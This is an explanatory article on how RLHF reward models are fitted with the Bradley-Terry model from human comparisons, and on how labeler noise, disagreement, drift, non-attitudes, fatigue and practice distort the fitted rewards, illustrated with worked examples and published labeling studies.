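# Learning reward models from labelers whose preferences shift as they label

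## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. Labelers, whom many papers call annotators or raters, supply the judgments. In the usual task, a labeler sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. This judgment is called a comparison. From many comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

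The standard method assumes that each labeler's preferences stay the same throughout labeling. People tire, gain practice and get used to what they see, so the assumption may well be false. How much that matters depends on how the method uses the assumption.

### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the training into three stages, which follow general training in text prediction. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates responses that people have written. Good written responses are expensive, and for a property like politeness there is rarely a single correct one. Reward modeling uses comparisons between responses, since comparing two is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which the prompt asks who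 the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma, while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The labeler preferred the longer response, and that choice is one data point for the reward model.

The reward model is often a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x.

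The last stage is policy optimization. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the rule by which a system chooses its actions; here it is the language model, written π. Training looks for the policy that maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − τ · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty the model could drift far from sensible text and exploit errors in the reward model. The exact solution has a simple form: the best policy multiplies the probability that π₀ gives to each response by exp(r(x, y)/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, does without a separate reward model, but Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward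 Learning*, points out that it keeps the same link between choices and reward differences.

In 2026 developers train models using human comparisons, judgments made by AI models and, for tasks such as mathematics, rewards that a program can check. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* describes training with checkable rewards as the newest type of post-training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material, and the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted by ConductAtlas, mentions paid workers who do "preference selection". But Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

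Lambert also describes how companies buy human comparisons, typically under a contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches. Labelers often answer on a graded scale, such as eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce these answers to a choice of A or B. The reward model may therefore receive weeks of comparisons with little more than the prompt, the two responses and the winner recorded for each.

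### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. For two responses A and B to the same prompt x, the probability that a labeler chooses A is

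P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's reward advantage grows. The reward difference can also be calculated from p, the probability of choosing A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm. If a labeler chooses A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so the reward difference is log 3, or about 1.10.

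| Probability of choosing A | Reward difference, A minus B |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

The developer does not know the probabilities, only the choices, and so looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood, a sum with one term for each comparison:

sum of log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response)).

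Suppose labelers compared A and B 100 times and chose A 75 times. If A's reward minus B's is d, the log-likelihood of these choices is 75 log σ(d) + 25 log σ(−d). It is −69.3 at d = 0 and −62.7 at d = 2, and it peaks at −56.2 when d = 1.10. At that peak, the model gives A a 75% chance of being chosen in each comparison, so the 25 choices of B are consistent with it. "Noise" here means this variation between repeated choices made with one fixed probability.

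The principle is the same for a neural network, except that training adjusts the network's parameters, which changes all the rewards at once. Liu and colleagues show that if training changes only the new output layer, the problem reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' internal representations.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. If two different sets of rewards lead to exactly the same choice probabilities, no number of comparisons can distinguish them, so the rewards are not identifiable.

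If the labeler's preferences are fixed, unlimited comparisons of A with B give the exact probability that the labeler chooses A. The logistic function is invertible, so this probability determines the exact difference r(x, A) − r(x, B). Suppose the same prompt has a third response C, and the labeler chooses A over B with probability 0.75 and B over C with probability 0.60. The reward differences are then 1.10 and 0.41. If the reward of C is set to zero, B has a reward of 0.41 and A has a reward of 1.50 (the sum before rounding). The model also predicts that the labeler would choose A over C with probability 0.82, even though nobody has observed that choice.

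Setting C to zero was arbitrary, since rewards of 5, 5.41 and 6.50 have the same differences and fit equally well. The comparisons therefore determine the rewards for one prompt up to a single additive constant, provided they link all the responses, directly or through a chain. If labelers had compared only A with B and C with D, each pair would have its own constant, and we couldn't tell from the data whether A is better than C. Fang and colleagues state the general result that when the comparisons are connected, one extra condition, such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero, makes the rewards unique.

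Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant. This constant doesn't affect policy optimization, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But the comparisons can't show that a response to one prompt is better than a response to a different prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn the strength of preferences, gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code. Such a dataset provides no basis for putting a poem and a program on one scale. A trained reward model will still output a number for each, but how those numbers compare depends on the network and its training procedure.

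With finite data, the best estimate of a reward can also be infinite. If A wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as A's reward grows. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite estimates exist exactly when, however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. A prompt with a single comparison can never meet this condition. To get around this, developers use one network to score all responses to all prompts, so that evidence from one prompt informs the scores for others, and they can also penalize extreme scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that, because the network is shared, the classical theory, which gives every item its own parameter, does not carry over directly to language models.

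The derivation also provides a test of the model. The reward differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must cancel, so the log-odds around this circle must sum to zero. Xing proves that on a connected set of comparisons, rewards exist if and only if this condition holds for every circle. The condition is demanding because ten responses form 45 pairs, each of which could have any choice probability, while the Bradley-Terry model has only nine free reward differences to match them.

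When the condition fails, the fitting procedure still returns an answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that with unlimited data, the fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears. The learned rewards therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developer collected, and they can put the options in the wrong order. In an example by Xing, labelers choose A over B and A over C about 60% of the time each, and B over C about 88% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fit ranks B first because B's large margin over C outweighs A's small margins over B and C.

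Comparisons of AI outputs provide some direct evidence of such failures. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two language models, and found circles whose log-odds differ from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. Xing attributes this to voters noticing some differences between answers more easily than others. Voters with different but stable tastes can also produce such circles, so the finding is evidence against a single scalar reward but doesn't establish the cause.

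### When the labeler's consistency is unknown

Two labelers can value responses identically and still differ in how reliably they pick the one they value more. Researchers express this with a further parameter β, the inverse temperature, which multiplies the reward difference:

P(A over B) = σ(β · (r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

A labeler with a large β almost always picks the response with the higher reward, while a labeler with a β near zero picks almost at random. The log-odds now equal β times the reward difference. For example, log-odds of 1.10 could come from β = 1 and a difference of 1.10, or from β = 2 and a difference of 0.55. If β is unknown, the comparisons determine the rewards only up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

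Most work sets β to 1 because changing the scale of the reward has the same effect, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). This convention is harmless for a single steady labeler, because policy optimization divides the reward by τ, so a developer whose rewards are all twice too large can double τ and get the same policy. It is no longer harmless when β varies from one comparison to the next. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both can produce choices near 50–50, and the standard fit assigns both a small reward difference. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot in general separate the two cases.

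The estimated size of a reward difference comes entirely from inconsistency in labelers' choices. A labeler who always picked the better response would reveal the ranking but not the size of the gaps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than noiseless ones do, but only because the noise follows the assumed formula exactly. Any other source of inconsistency in a labeler's choices therefore distorts the estimated gaps.

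### Whole trajectories and single steps

RLHF was developed partly in robotics and games, where a person compares two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards given less weight. If labelers compare whole trajectories, the argument above applies to returns. Drawing on work by Skalse and colleagues, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) state in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the choice probabilities determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one additive constant.

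Comparisons of whole trajectories do not necessarily determine the reward of each step. Suppose a robot must pass through a doorway to reach a table. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the doorway and 0 for going on to the table, and another gives 0 and then 1. Every completed trip has a return of 1 under both, so comparisons of completed trips cannot distinguish them. Such a shift is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where Φ is some function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's term. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward function except for potential shaping with Φ equal across all starting states and arbitrary changes to the rewards of steps that can never occur in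 a trajectory. If labelers could also compare arbitrary fragments, including single steps, the reward of every possible step would be identifiable.

The returns are enough to choose a policy, at least in the environment where the labelers made their comparisons. In language models, the distinction between returns and rewards often disappears because developers commonly treat the whole response as one action with one reward.

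All of this assumes that people choose by the sum of rewards, which Knox and colleagues doubt. They describe one clip of a car speeding toward a wall it has not yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards so far, though most people would presumably prefer the second. In human comparisons they collected in a simulated grid world, a model based on how far each clip departs from the best available decisions predicted choices better than one based on the sum of rewards. An identifiability result holds only for labelers who choose as its model describes.

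### What the result assumes

If preferences are fixed, unlimited comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt, and up to a scale factor if β is unknown. The derivation uses four assumptions about the labeler.

- Each pair of responses has one choice probability, which depends only on the difference between two fixed rewards. When a developer pools the work of many labelers, the assumption extends to all of them, and stable differences in taste already violate it.
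- Choices are independent. Given the rewards, the outcome of one comparison carries no information about the outcome of another, which is why the log-likelihood is a plain sum. Fang and colleagues add that the selection of pairs must not depend on the rewards either.
- Time has no effect. A response has the same reward in the first week of a contract as in the sixth, although OpenAI warned of "labeler drift" as early as 2020 and statisticians have versions of the model in which rewards vary with time.
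- Earlier items have no effect. The labeler approaches each comparison as if it were the first, an assumption that Lang and colleagues make explicit when they describe the human in their analysis as stateless.

The fitted rewards show none of the four, because the log-likelihood has no term for when a choice was made or what came before it. Shuffling the comparisons doesn't change the log-likelihood. Suppose one labeler chooses A over B in 90 of the first 100 comparisons and 60 of the next 100, while another chooses A in 75 of each 100. The standard method gives a reward difference of 1.10 for both and treats the first labeler's change as noise.

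## Telling a changed preference from noise, disagreement and no preference

The labeler who went from choosing A 90 times in 100 to 60 times in 100 has almost certainly changed in some way. Changes are rarely this clear in real labeling data, because most pairs appear only once and choices vary for several reasons.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives the time in one sentence, and response B adds advice about egg size and altitude. The chance that a labeler chooses A can follow five patterns.

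| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeated choices differ although the choice probability is fixed | The labeler always has a 75% chance of choosing A, so sometimes chooses B |
| Heterogeneity | Labelers have different but stable choice probabilities | One labeler always has a 90% chance of choosing A, another always 60% |
| Drift | A labeler's choice probability changes as time passes, whatever the cause | The chance is 90% in the first week and 60% in the second |
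| History dependence | The choice probability varies with what the labeler has already seen or chosen | The chance is 90% after 10 earlier items and 60% after 300 |
| Path dependence | The same earlier items in a different order leave a different choice probability | The chance is 90% if a brief response came first and 60% if a detailed one did |

Tiredness that grows with the number of items labeled is history-dependent but not path-dependent. After the same 300 items, a labeler is equally tired whatever order the items came in. This holds even if long responses are more tiring than short ones, because the tiredness from each item adds up to the same total in any order.

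The first response a labeler reads can set the standard for later ones. Suppose a labeler has read one detailed response and one brief one, and judges every later response against whichever came first. When comparing a short response A with a longer response B, the labeler finds A thin if the detailed response came first and B padded if the brief one did, even though they had already read the same two responses in either case.

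Drift and history dependence can occur separately. A labeler may have less patience for long answers in the evening, which is drift that doesn't depend on earlier responses. If each response affects only the next choice, there is history dependence without a lasting trend, because the probabilities go up and down from item to item while the weekly average stays the same.

Counting how often labelers chose each option cannot separate these cases. Two labelers who choose A 90% and 60% of the time, doing equal shares of the work, choose it as often overall as one labeler who stays at 75% or one who moves from 90% to 60%. Labeler identities would reveal the differences between labelers, and timestamps would reveal the drift. A developer also needs a record of what each labeler saw earlier to find history dependence, and needs labelers who saw the same items in different orders to find path dependence.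 Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to analysis often have timestamps, less reliably have labeler identities, and usually lack any record of earlier items, workload or breaks.

### How a labeler's state enters a choice

A labeler's state, written s, is whatever about the labeler at that moment affects the choice, such as tiredness or a standard of comparison. A state can affect choices without changing what the labeler prefers. An extended Bradley-Terry model keeps the possibilities apart:

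p = σ(β(s) · [r(y, s) − r(y′, s)] + b(s))

Here y is the response on the left of the screen, y′ is the one on the right, and p is the probability that the labeler chooses y. The reward r(y, s) and the consistency β(s) now both depend on the state s. The new term b(s) is a bias toward one side of the screen, positive for the left and negative for the right.

Suppose at first β is 1, b is 0 and A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

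| Change in the labeler's state | Chance of choosing A on the left | Chance of choosing A on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Every reward rises by 1 | 75% | 75% |
| β falls from 1 to 0.5 | 63% | 63% |
| b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 83% | 65% |
| A's advantage falls from 1.10 to −0.41 | 40% | 40% |

If a good mood, say, raises all of a labeler's scores equally, the shift cancels when responses are compared, like any constant added to the rewards. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, found that judges' scores for search results rose by 1.09 points on a 100-point scale per hour of work. That rise would disappear in comparisons if it applied equally to all scores, so evidence that ratings drift is not enough to show that comparisons do. The shift doesn't cancel when a mood favors some responses more than others, for example friendly ones over curt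 ones.

A lower β moves every probability toward 50% but does not change which response the labeler is more likely to choose, as long as β stays positive and the labeler has no bias toward one side.

Developers can counter a bias toward the response on the left by randomizing which side each response appears on. In the example, A then wins 74% of the pooled choices, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.04. The bias no longer favors either response, but it still makes the estimated difference slightly too small.

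A labeler's preference has changed only if the reward differences have changed. In a single pair, such a change can look exactly like a change in β. When the chance of choosing A falls from 90% to 60%, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41. Either A's reward advantage has shrunk to 18% of its earlier value, or the labeler values both responses as before and β has dropped by the same proportion.

Comparisons of several pairs can help tell a changed preference from a change in noise, because a change in β multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor. If a labeler's preference for short answers fades while their preference for correct ones holds, a change in β alone cannot explain it. But if all reward differences shrink in the same proportion, the comparisons will look the same as if β had fallen.

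Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a simpler formula, in which the state affects only the rewards:

p = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

Because the formula has no separate β, a labeler who becomes careless looks like one whose rewards have moved closer together. The formula also can't describe a habit of clicking on the left, because the rewards do not depend on where a response appears. It does suit the paper's hypothesis that labelers under sustained strain come to favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation, since that would be a change in r.

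The missing terms matter for diagnosis because a careless labeler may need a break, whereas if a labeler's preference has changed, the developer has to decide which preference to train on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the effects of labelers' states average out if the states are independent and centered on a stable preference, but persist if the states mostly push in one direction. They offer a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data from labelers.

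### What repeated items can prove

When a labeler sees the same comparison twice, noise alone produces many flips (different choices the second time), so a flip doesn't by itself show that the labeler's preference changed. Suppose the labeler chooses A with a fixed probability p and the two choices are independent. The chance of A then B is p(1 − p), and the chance of B then A is the same, so the flip rate is 2p(1 − p). This is 18% for p = 0.90 and 37.5% for p = 0.75, and it peaks at 50% when the labeler finds the responses equally good (p = 0.5).

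Now suppose the probability of choosing A is 0.90 at the first showing and 0.60 at the second. The labeler switches from A to B in 0.90 × 0.40 = 36% of repeats and from B to A in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. The total flip rate is 42%, only slightly more than the 37.5% that noise alone produced. But drift makes flips in one direction more common than in the other, and the difference between the two rates equals the change in the choice probability, here 30 percentage points.

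McNemar's test checks whether the flips divide evenly between the two directions, as they should without drift. It ignores repeats on which the labeler gave the same answer. With 36 flips one way and 6 the other, the test statistic is (36 − 6)²/(36 + 6) = 21.4, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test is valid even if some comparisons are harder than others, because without drift, flips in either direction are equally likely for each comparison.

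When the repeats involve many different pairs, though, "A" and "B" are arbitrary names, so the developer has to classify the choices by a feature that can be compared in every pair, such as length. A labeler who has come to like long answers will flip from short to long more often than from long to short. If the developer classifies the same choices by politeness instead, the flips may balance and the drift may go unnoticed.

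More flips in one direction than the other also show only that choice probabilities have changed. Halving β lowers a labeler's probability of choosing A from 90% to 75%, so 22.5% of repeated labels flip away from A and 7.5% flip toward it, even though the labeler's preference hasn't changed. A labeler who remembers the first answer may also repeat it, which hides flips of both kinds.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two annotators classified 1,000 uses of the phrase individually, without comparing them, as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled. In each of two batches, each annotator saw 40 early items again later under new identifiers, for a total of 80 repeats each.

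The two annotators gave the same label again to 61 and 67 of the 80 items. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. McNemar's exact test gave p-values of 1 and 0.5, so there was no sign of drift.

The test had little chance of finding a change. With two flips, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, and with seven, only a 7–0 split would have been significant at the 5% level. The repeats were also in the same batch as the originals, so they could not show a change between batches, which the annotators labeled on different days. There may have been such a change, because the second annotator labeled 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second.

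Repeats also help separate noise from real differences between labelers. Two labelers with the same choice probability disagree with each other as often as each flips, meaning gives a different answer on a repeat. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, they disagree more often than their average flip rate by (p₁ − p₂)². For 0.90 and 0.60, the flip rates are 18% and 48%, which average 33%, while the two labelers disagree 42% of the time, a difference of 9 points, or 0.30².

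In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, the two annotators agreed with each other on 74% of items and with their own earlier labels on 76% and 84%. They agreed less on the label "annoying", which one gave 91 times and the other 66 times, but both gave to only 19 items. The researchers conclude that the disagreement comes more from differences between the annotators than from noise in each one's labels.

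Evaluations of search engines provide a much larger set of near-repeats. Judges for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) also classify single items, deciding whether each document is relevant to a search topic. Normally one judge handles each topic. Some of the documents are nearly identical, so researchers can check a judge's consistency afterward. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) found that judges gave the two documents different labels in 15% to 24% of near-identical pairs, depending on the collection and on whether there were two or three grades of relevance.

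The percentages alone are compatible with steady noise. The researchers counted only pairs in which the judge had called at least one document relevant. A judge with a fixed probability p of saying "relevant" gives different labels in a fraction 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) of these pairs. For p = 0.91 this is about 17%, close to the rates they found with two grades.

Steady noise does not easily explain the timing. In all five collections, pairs with different labels were further apart in the judging order than pairs with matching labels, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In the collection from the sixth TREC, the average separation was 133 documents for pairs with different labels and 32 for pairs with matching labels. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010) argue in *Relatively Relevant* that random error would not produce such a difference, and conclude that the judges' idea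 of relevance shifted.

Memory is another possible explanation. A judge who remembers a recent verdict can repeat it, even if a fresh judgment would be just as noisy as before. Scholer and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when a similar document had appeared shortly before the second of the pair, perhaps because it reminded them of the first. The pattern is strong evidence against independent choices with a fixed probability, but it doesn't show whether the judges' standard changed or their memory of it faded.

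### Whether there is a preference to change

All of this assumes the labeler has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many responses in RLHF data express no preference. They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decision-making.

A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated over time. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Paul Slovic described this in 1995. A familiar sign of it is that people choose differently when the same odds are described as a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

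In the formula above, a labeler with a constructed preference has rewards that vary with the state, because different considerations are prominent at different moments. A labeler with a non-attitude has no reward difference between the responses in any state, so they choose one at random or by its position on the screen. But a labeler who has considered two responses and finds them equally good also chooses each half the time, so repeating the same comparison cannot distinguish indifference from having no opinion.

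Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets of ratings, not comparisons. In PRISM, as *PRISM-X* (2026) describes, participants talked with language models and rated the responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the underlying scores from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

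These figures are an imperfect measure of instability. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, and a person with steady preferences may score different responses differently. The inconsistency rate also depends on which pairs are counted. A robustness check in the same paper used the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool, and 55% of its 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent.

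The similarity threshold for PluriHarms was looser, 0.7 instead of 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, which supply 392 of the observations, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a careful annotator should score the two differently. In one such pair, one prompt asks about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other asks about teenagers aged 14 to 16.

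The three remaining pairs are more informative because a researcher had judged that the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these cases. In a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave scores that far apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, because the differences went in both directions, as they would if they were noise. In a pair about disabling a reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, so one wording consistently seemed more harmful. This looks like a framing effect, though only one researcher judged the pairs equivalent, and another might find a real difference between these two requests.

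The most direct evidence for non-attitudes comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a person scored identical responses from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified each case by reading it.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
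| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

In this table, non-attitudes make up 57% of 44 cases selected for being inconsistent. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lists 68,371 rated responses in all. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their selection cannot show how common non-attitudes are in general.

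The classification also rests largely on the content of the exchange. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about such an exchange, which helps explain why all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar messages ended up in that category. A participant who moved the slider carelessly would produce the same scores as one with no preference. A participant whose view of a greeting depended on the rest of the conversation might also do so, because the researchers matched exchanges only by prompt, response and model.

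The 44 may also not all be repeats over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model at each turn. If the model produced the same text twice, the two scores could come from one screen, and a difference between them would not be evidence of drift.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

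This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the removed ratings carried no information. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could by itself explain a link between consistency and severity. Removing any group of annotators would flip some close majorities, so the natural comparison is with removing the same number at random. If lenient annotators have a stable but different view of harm, the filter discards real disagreement along with noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

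They also answer several objections, including that careless labelers explain the results. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. This counts against carelessness as the whole explanation, but someone who passes every check can still lose attention on a dull item such as a greeting.

Another objection is that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for annotators and items, could account for the inconsistencies. They respond that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, because non-attitudes carry no information about values while constructed preferences carry some. That is a good reason to distinguish the two, but their method does so by judging the content, and they admit that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same behavior.

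They argue that the effects of wording or context need not cancel, so inconsistencies may not average out over many labels. The reactor prompts support this argument. They concede that how common the problem is in practice remains an open question. They also accept that many RLHF judgments, especially between responses of clearly different quality, probably reflect stable preferences, and that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question.

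Labelers can disagree even when each is perfectly consistent. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may give the same answer as before whenever a question is repeated. This disagreement appears in the data as heterogeneity, although clearer instructions might remove it.

The case that non-attitudes are common in comparisons therefore rests mainly on survey research and its similarity to labeling tasks that involve contested values. Comparisons could test this more directly. A labeler who is indifferent between two greetings should still reliably choose either one over an insult, while a labeler with no opinion about greetings of any kind would keep changing their answers.

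## Fatigue and practice over a labeling session

Over several hours of work, a labeler may tire, gain skill, or do both. Either process could change the labels, and the two share some visible signs.

### What fatigue and practice would change

A tired labeler may read less carefully, which makes choices less consistent and lowers β. They may also fall back on a default answer, such as the response on the left or the middle of a rating scale. Or they may stop weighing qualities that take time to check, such as whether a date is correct or code runs, while still weighing those they can see at a glance, such as whether a response is well organized.

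A labeler who tires and stops checking facts can come to prefer the worse response. Suppose response A is correct, while response B reads better but contains a hidden error. For a fresh labeler, correctness adds 1.5 to A's reward and better prose adds 0.4 to B's, so A leads by 1.1 and the labeler chooses it 75% of the time. If the labeler stops checking facts, B leads by 0.4 and the labeler chooses A only 40% of the time. Lower consistency alone could not bring that rate below 50%.

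Practice works against these effects. Labelers learn the guidelines, find quicker ways to check a response and settle on a standard, so their choices may become more consistent. They may also start to notice errors they missed at first.

| Observation | If fatigue dominates | If practice dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Often falls, because labelers check less | Falls, because labelers check faster |
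| Answers to repeated items | Less consistent | More consistent |
| Errors on items with a known answer | More frequent | Less frequent |
| Default answers | More frequent | Less frequent |
| Labels after a long break | Return to the earlier pattern | Mostly keep the change |

Labeling speed is the easiest of these to record and the least informative. Breaks and items with known answers would be more informative, but most of the studies below lack them.

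### Ratings and classifications within a session

Judges around the world rate search results for Bing on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. Thomas and colleagues analyzed several hundred thousand ratings in which a judge scored a single web page on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect". They converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors kept checking their work. Microsoft paid the judges by the hour, so they gained little by rushing.

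The researchers defined a session as a series of ratings with no break longer than an hour. Besides the rise of 1.09 points per hour, they found that consecutive scores moved closer together and that each rating took 0.16 seconds less than the one before. If that trend is linear, a judge spends about 16 seconds less on the hundredth page than on the first.

Thomas and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to fatigue. Judges had to consider a page's expertise and geographic fit as well as its topic, and a tired judge may assume a page is adequate instead of checking. Practice would also make judges faster, but it would not obviously raise the scores they give. The researchers also mention that the screen layout may have made good scores easier to click.

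Raising all of a judge's scores by the same amount would not affect comparisons between responses. But if a tired judge's scores for two responses both move toward the same default, the difference between them shrinks, and the probability of choosing either one moves toward 50%.

Scores also varied with the hour of the day. They were almost 2 points above average at 2 p.m. local time and well below average between 2 and 6 a.m. The difference remained after adjusting for how generously each judge usually scored, so it was not only because different judges work at night. Scores also shifted by up to two points with the day of the week. Judges in the United States were more generous at weekends, and judges in Spain were severe on Mondays. Thomas and colleagues suggest daily changes in mood as one explanation. Time of day is also hard to separate from fatigue, because a session that starts in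 the morning continues into the hours when scores are highest.

These shifts are small on a 100-point scale, but when Bing compares two versions of its ranking algorithm, they usually differ by a few points at most. If judges rated the old version before dawn and the new one after lunch, the new one could look better just because of the timing.

Labels can also shift over shorter sessions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied 908 people in the United States who classified tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. Each person received one batch of 50 tweets, and the dataset contains 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hateful" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive".

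The researchers randomly assigned tweets to batches and randomized the order within each batch, but everyone who received a batch saw the same order, so each tweet had only one position. If the tweets near the end of the batches happened to be milder, that chance difference would appear in the labels of all fifteen annotators per tweet, and adding more annotators would not remove it.

The reported standard error for hate speech is 0.00015 per position, about what 44,550 independent annotations would give. But people who read the same tweet tend to agree about it. If they agreed perfectly, there would in effect be only 3,000 observations, and the standard error would be about 0.0006, as large as the estimated slope of −0.00057. Actual agreement is somewhere in between, so the decline may well be real, but it is less certain than the reported p-value below 0.001 suggests.

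Two versions of the task provide a check that does not depend on position. In one, annotators judged all 50 tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language. In the other, they answered the two questions in the opposite order. The fitted trends imply that annotators called the tweets offensive about 59% of the time when this question came first and 54% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures are 33% and 32%. Both differences are in the same direction as the decline, and milder content cannot explain them because the tweets are the same. But by the second pass, annotators had also read every tweet and answered another question about it, so tiredness is not the only possible explanation.

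Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue or boredom as the explanation, because the decline did not vary across the five versions of the task as it would be expected to if earlier questions had caused it. But they say their data cannot test the cause. Practice could also explain the decline, since a labeler who learned to tell crude jokes from real hostility would use both labels less often.

### Changes over weeks

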